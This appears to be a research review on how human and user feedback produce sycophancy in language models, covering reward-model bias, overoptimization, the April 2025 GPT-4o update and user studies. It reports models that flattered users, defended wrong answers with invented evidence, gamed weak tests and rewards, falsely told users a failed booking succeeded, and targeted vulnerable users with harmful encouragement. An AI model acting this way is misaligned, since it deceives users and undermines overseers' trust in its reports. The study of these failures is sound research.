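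To see whether human feedback could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A simple statistical model used these features to predict which answer the annotators had preferred, and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful answers.

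"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found a larger problem when it tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also mostly preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

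A model can also learn to be convincing without being right. Wen's group trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known solutions. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then judged the output from before and after reinforcement learning, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The rewards came from three sources, including Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from different models:

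| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Judgements made without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passage questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up doing worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reward model had learned from careful labels by people with no time limit, but this didn't prevent the problem.

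Wen and colleagues found that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programs they wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented references as a similar case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure but does worse at what it stands for. The paper points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that looks sourced, and that developers who collect preferences usually skip this expensive step.

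### How training amplifies agreement

The step from a biased reward to a biased model has a fairly simple mathematical description, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. If the starting model gives answer y with probability p₀(y), and the answer earns reward r(y), the trained model gives it with probability

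$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

The number β is the optimisation pressure. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and 0 for one that corrects it. The probability of agreement changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

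where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than corrections.

Suppose a user wrongly thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0, and β is 1. Training multiplies the agreeing answers' share by e, or about 2.72, which raises it from 0.30 to 0.82, and leaves the corrections at 0.70. Agreeing answers then make up 0.82 of a total of 1.52, or about 54%. If only 1% of the starting model's answers agree, the same training raises agreement to 2.7%.

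A model that is already confident of the facts is therefore fairly safe under weak pressure, but the protection doesn't last. The table shows how agreement grows with β. In the last column the reward gap is only 0.24, which corresponds to annotators who choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time when everything else is equal. That is about the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma's analysis:

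| β | Starts at 30%, gap of 1 | Starts at 1%, gap of 1 | Starts at 30%, gap of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 76% | 6.9% | 41% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 99.6% | 83% |

Real rewards vary within each group of answers, so stronger pressure can also reverse the effect. Suppose agreeing answers always earn 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and the other 1% are excellent and earn 5. With β at 1, agreement rises slightly, from 30% to 32%. With β at 2, it falls to 1.4%, because the few excellent corrections outweigh everything else. A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can have the opposite effect.

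Counting how often annotators prefer agreement is not enough to predict whether the reward model will favour it on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance that an agreeing answer beats a correction. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers each win 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so offensive that they win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the reward model scores them lower than corrections on average.

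Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour answers that agree with the user. Annotators may find agreement kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may have the same misconception themselves. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers.

One study measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user also stated a mistaken belief or objected to the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts.

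The direction of this tilt predicted how optimisation would change a model's answers. A different model generated N answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N selection. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. The same model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

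The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain than the mechanism. The instruction to agree may have made the answers more encouraging in tone, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured preference for agreement may be a preference for style. One of the prompts asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, so agreeing wouldn't really have been a mistake. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models.

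### When more optimisation makes answers worse

Even when human judges are unbiased, a reward model copies them imperfectly, and optimising too hard for its scores eventually makes answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which served as the true reward, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

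They measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimised model is than the original to give its answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward gained from best-of-N selection and from reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\gamma d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\gamma\ln d)$$

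where the constants α and γ depend on the method and on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2γ), and by twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers found this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

Random error in the scores can't easily explain the decline. If an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. The scores overstate the improvement, but choosing higher-scoring answers never lowers average quality. For average quality to fall, extreme errors must be more common than in a normal distribution, or the errors must depend on the kind of answer, as when a reward model overrates some unusual style.

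More preference data postponed the decline and raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data. Gao and colleagues also found that training once on four times as many comparisons raised true reward substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times did not raise it. Larger reward models helped too. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their true reward peaked after about the same amount of optimisation.

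Newer work gives a rule for how much data helps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Extra optimisation is useful only until K reaches about ln M, so a developer with more comparisons can safely optimise harder. The benefit grows very slowly, however. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Nobody has yet tested this trend with human preferences.

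In both of these experiments, the model that supplied the labels also defined what a good answer was, so the reward model improved as more data brought it closer to that model. When people supply the labels, matching them more closely includes copying their biases. A reward model that predicted annotators' ratings perfectly would still reward flattery if the annotators liked it, and the decline that Gao's group measured would never appear in the annotators' ratings. Wen's results look much like this, since approval went up while accuracy didn't.

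Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the language model close to its starting point. In Gao's experiments, this worked no better than stopping training earlier, although the researchers warned that the result might depend on their settings.

### Where in training sycophancy arises

RLHF is only partly responsible for sycophancy. Sharma's group had found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that this training increased only some forms of sycophancy. The most detailed evidence comes from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 versions of models from five families. Each family included the pretrained model and at least one later version, and most of the tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

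The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions and separated two things that earlier tests had mixed up. A model's lead is how strongly it preferred its own answer before anyone objected, and the push is how much a suggestion reduced that lead. If a model thinks C is 20 times as likely as B, its lead is ln 20, or about 3, so suggesting B changes its answer only if the push is larger than that. Post-training made the typical lead between two and twenty times larger. A post-trained model may therefore change its answer less often than a pretrained one, even though the same suggestion moves it just as far.

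Deference to a claim in the prompt, measured by push, comes from pretraining. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who usually gets things wrong. The researchers compared ten pairs of suggestions in pretrained and released models across four datasets, and the order within the pair was the same in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this effect isn't deference, because merely mentioning an answer as one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying it was right.

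Models learn to give way to users in conversation during post-training. In tests where the user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or another answer, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Post-trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the question.

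This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues cite another study from 2026 in which it grew mainly during preference training, so the stage at which it grows seems to depend on the developer's methods. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because developers often take their example answers from models that have already been through preference training. The tests also used only single-letter answers, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

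A study by researchers at Meta questions whether annotators favour flattery at all. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts matched those of most human raters on 92% of a test set. In three preference datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more agreeable than its rival:

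| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as with valid factual claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, preferred answers were more agreeable by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so this fits Shapira's suggestion that people are most biased when they wrote the prompt. However, the datasets also differ in their annotators and subjects, which could explain the gap just as well.

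These results weaken the claim that annotators generally reward flattery, but they don't rule out human feedback as a cause of flattery in models. Shapira's formula shows that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a reward model trained mostly on users who are right may learn to favour agreement even when users are wrong. They didn't train any models on the datasets to test this.

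Some sycophancy arises only when people use a model. Putting a short user profile before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Better preference data might make models less sensitive to user profiles, but it can't solve the problem alone.

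### Alternatives to human approval

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. In the example about muscle and fat, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is 1. This cancels the whole advantage of agreeing, so agreement stays at 30%.

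But it doesn't fall below 30%. If a model has already learned to agree with false claims during supervised fine-tuning, this penalty leaves the habit in place, and removing it takes a larger penalty. The researchers didn't test their penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also requires a program that can recognise both a false claim and agreement with it. Agreement is often implicit, and a penalised model may learn to flatter users in ways the program misses. Penalising all agreement would remove the need to recognise false claims, but would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

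Developers can also change the preference data. Bhattacharjee's group recommends checking how often users are right in each part of a dataset and giving more weight to cases where annotators rewarded a needed correction. This keeps the human judgements but changes what the reward model is likely to learn from them.

Another approach is to have a language model judge the answers using written principles, as Anthropic proposed in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. These principles can require honesty even when people would rather hear something else. Sharma's group also made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic simply by putting an explicit request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation. On the hardest misconceptions, the researchers had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers and let a reward model choose the best. The chosen answer was sycophantic about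 75% of the time with Claude 2's ordinary reward model, and about 25% of the time with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

But AI judges can learn to reward agreement from the principles themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, Claude Opus wrote that the judge should reward answers that avoided correcting users, even on matters of fact. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a rubric that favoured it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap grew with optimisation, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, as Shapira's analysis would predict.

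An average gap of 3 points is modest, and the researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause trouble. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment shows that a developer should test a rubric on cases where the user is wrong before training with it, but not that rubrics usually make models sycophantic. Changing how AI judges reach their verdicts may also help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate makes models less likely to exploit AI feedback.

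Rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid, avoid the problem of models learning to please a judge, but a model can still exploit a weak check. In Wen's programming experiment, researchers rewarded the model for success on the two simplest tests for each problem, out of 34 on average. They chose this reward because their human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed those tests but were still wrong. Developers can fix such a check by adding harder tests. A reward model that favours flattery is harder to fix because it may be correctly reproducing its annotators' preferences. Developers still need human or AI judges for requests such as advice about a quarrel.

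## Learning from the users of deployed chatbots

People who use a chatbot constantly judge its answers, including answers that no automatic check can score, such as advice about a quarrel. Their reactions cost the developer almost nothing. But most users never react, and those who do mainly show how an answer made them feel at the time. Training on their reactions can also change who uses the model and what they ask it.

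### From a user's reaction to the next model

After a company releases a model, users give some answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for corrections, edit the text, and continue or leave the conversation. The company uses some of these signals in further training. The next model answers differently, so users bring it different requests and reward different things. A model therefore affects its successors through the people who judge it, unlike in model collapse, where the effect comes through the text it writes.

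A model can look better than it is when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 60% of users enjoy praise and approve of 80% of a flattering model's answers, while the other 40% dislike praise and approve of 40%. Overall approval is 64%. If half of the users who dislike praise stop using the chatbot, approval among the remaining users is 70%, although the model hasn't changed.

Meta has published unusually exact figures on how often users react to its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. They trained a reward model on a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. At that rate, collecting the hearts takes about 100 million messages. By comparison, OpenAI got at least 200,000 comparisons for InstructGPT from about 40 contractors. User feedback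 is therefore plentiful only for a company with a very large audience, but such a company keeps receiving new labels free of charge.

Developers decide which answers paid annotators judge, whereas users choose which answers to react to. At Meta, users gave hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly way to say goodbye. A correct answer about tax would usually get no reaction, and Han's group labelled every answer without a heart 0, whether it was good or bad. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

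Users know things that annotators have to guess, such as whether a letter suits the person it is for. But a quick reaction can't show whether the letter worked. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and continued use isn't the same as benefit, since someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to come back.

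### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

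OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the cause was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more cautious about the cause. It says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the problem when combined with the others.

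The company believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data is a plausible but unproven cause.

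A small change in the reward weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering one 2 points more. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.7 points. At 70% it leads by 0.1, but at 60% the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Reinforcement learning can then amplify this small advantage. OpenAI did not give the actual weights in either account.

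Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so this test partly repeated the signal that the model had trained on. It could show that the training had pleased users, but it was a poor way to find out whether pleasing them was harmful.

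Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't an explicit part of their testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good test results and happy users, and it launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The plan that most directly affected training was to revise how it collected and used feedback, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

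### When training on reactions helps

User feedback can improve a model, depending on the signal and how hard the developer optimises for it. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but different weights on the predicted chance of a heart. The researchers then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users:

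| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain of 9.7% is quite uncertain, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 19%.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking. Messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn to a user typing gibberish. But goodbyes explain little of the total gain. If they doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues considered the main change. Hearts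 increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

Han and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness and safety manageable, and consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a good balance. That description seems fair for a 4% loss, but 16% is a lot to give up for more hearts. The two versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which could make a chatbot less useful to someone whose request is unclear.

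A user's next message contains more information than a heart reaction, because users often say what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether training on the content of these messages helped more than knowing only whether they were positive or negative. The content helped on short questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones.

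Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results by letting the model work out what a message implied. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, and the model answers "YES, water is wet". The user complains that they wanted only one word. The training program adds this complaint to the original prompt and computes how likely the model would now be to write each token of its old answer. The learning signal for token i is

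$$A_i=\ln\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where π is the model's probability, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and y_{<i} is the part of the answer before token i. If the complaint lowers the probability of a comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.05, the signal is about −2.5, and training makes that comma less likely. The model effectively teaches itself to answer as it would have if it had known what the user would say next. No one has to label anything.

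The researchers trained models on 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Qwen 3 8B improved on all five benchmarks. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. Neither of the two Olmo 3 versions gained as much as 2 points on any benchmark.

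These are useful gains from data that companies usually ignore, although the conversations came from a curated subset of a larger collection. The method also depends on the model being able to tell justified complaints from mistaken ones. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models often give up a correct answer when a user objects. Training on a mistaken complaint could therefore teach a model to drop the correct answer permanently, and none of the five benchmarks tests for this.

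### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards create a similar loop outside any company's product. Votes on Chatbot Arena determine a public ranking of models, and developers can use the site's conversations and votes to train models to do well on it. The voters at least compare two answers, which users who click a thumbs-up usually don't. But voters may never act on the advice, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they tend to favour agreement, even with invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

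*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some companies could also influence their rankings by testing many models in private and publishing only the best score. It identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, and the company would appear to have made a better model just by testing more versions.

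They also found that companies had unequal access to the data. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all data from the site, while 83 open-weight models had received 29.7% combined. In their experiments, training on a limited amount of such data improved results on Arena-style prompts by up to 112%. A company whose models appear more often also collects more examples of what voters like, which increases its advantage. A higher rank may therefore reflect familiarity with these voters more than general ability.

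### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. A conversation can give it much more information about a user, and it may treat some users differently from others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a few users reward harmful answers.

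"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes experiments in which researchers trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as the urge to take drugs. Some of them approved when the chatbot encouraged these urges, and the model learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from what they had written about themselves, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

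A model can raise its average reward by targeting particular users. Suppose 2% of users rate encouragement +1 and sensible advice −1, while the other 98% do the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Encouraging only the 2% and giving everyone else sensible advice earns 1. The reward doesn't penalize this targeting, and an A/B test that compares average ratings would show a slight improvement of 0.04 over sensible advice for everyone.

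Williams and colleagues found similar problems when users couldn't see what the chatbot had done. In a simulated booking service, an error prevented the booking, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in that weather.

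Another safeguard, mixing in ordinary safety data, was even more misleading. In the therapy setting, this data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. These tests contain few prompts like the conversations in which the models learned to cause harm. Developers therefore need to check how a model responds to the kinds of users and requests it was trained on.

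The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and they acknowledge that some of this feedback was unrealistic. They also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to recognise, though the model also learned to target them without such descriptions. The experiment doesn't measure how common such users are, but it shows that they can affect training even when they are rare. This matters for a chatbot with many users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2% of them would have been 10 million people.

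### Whether users prefer agreement

Experiments with people give mixed results on how much agreement they want and how it affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In a set of statements about deception, illegality and other harmful conduct, they endorsed 47% of the actions.

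The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. For general advice and harmful conduct, they counted only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, so its advice rate is based on less than a third of its answers.

Cheng's group then studied the effects on 2,405 people in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot took the side of only half of them. Those it supported rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made them trust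 it less, but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and, in the live conversations, said they were 13% more likely to return for similar questions. This preference matters most for training because a developer who rewards high ratings or return visits would reward the answers that had made people less willing to apologise.

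But the comparison was between a chatbot that approved of users' behaviour and one that disapproved, and no group decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included such a group in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They had 1,510 Americans make decisions in 30 tasks, on matters such as investments, gifts to strangers and forecasts. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more supportive, or decided without AI.

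The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it made answers more accurate on questions that had a right answer. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart. The more supportive chatbot, for which 77% of considerations were favourable, had no significant effect on the gap between people with opposite leanings. Extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of advice but didn't make these decisions more extreme than they were without advice.

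People didn't want the extra sycophancy either. They rated the more supportive chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that last difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. This is good evidence against a steady rise in this form of sycophancy, but weaker evidence about flattery in long personal conversations or in an update that a company withdraws after a few days.

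The two studies are compatible if users like some agreement but dislike too much. Cheng's group compared ratings of approving and disapproving answers, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ratings of a chatbot that tended to agree with users and one that agreed even more. The topics also differ, and someone who hears that they behaved badly towards a friend has more reason to be upset than someone who hears an argument against an investment.

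### Why user choice may not be enough

If users prefer a moderate amount of agreement, competition between companies could stop sycophancy from growing but still leave it higher than is good for people. Users usually see only one answer, and they may not notice what it leaves out. In Cheng's experiments, sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". Other people affected by the answer, such as a friend who never gets an apology, don't rate the conversation.

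Some users notice sycophancy and take steps against it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users tested the chatbot with deliberately weak business ideas, compared its answers with those of other models, or pretended to be someone else. But people who discuss sycophancy online are more likely than most to have noticed it. The researchers also found users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who sought affirming answers for emotional support, so a model that always challenged its users could harm some of them.

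Developers can limit the influence of user feedback. At Meta, Han and colleagues tried giving it several different weights and checked each for signs of reward hacking. They also suggest, as future work, rewarding hearts only for answers that already have a high helpfulness score, so that a model can't make up for a poor answer with a cheerful tone. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction addresses the cause more directly, but Han's group warns that long-term outcomes such as continued use are much harder to predict from a single answer.

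Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem and propose that regulators require sycophancy audits before a model's release. OpenAI also responded in 2025 by letting users choose between several default personalities. This helps people who find flattery annoying, but someone who wants a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel can choose that too.
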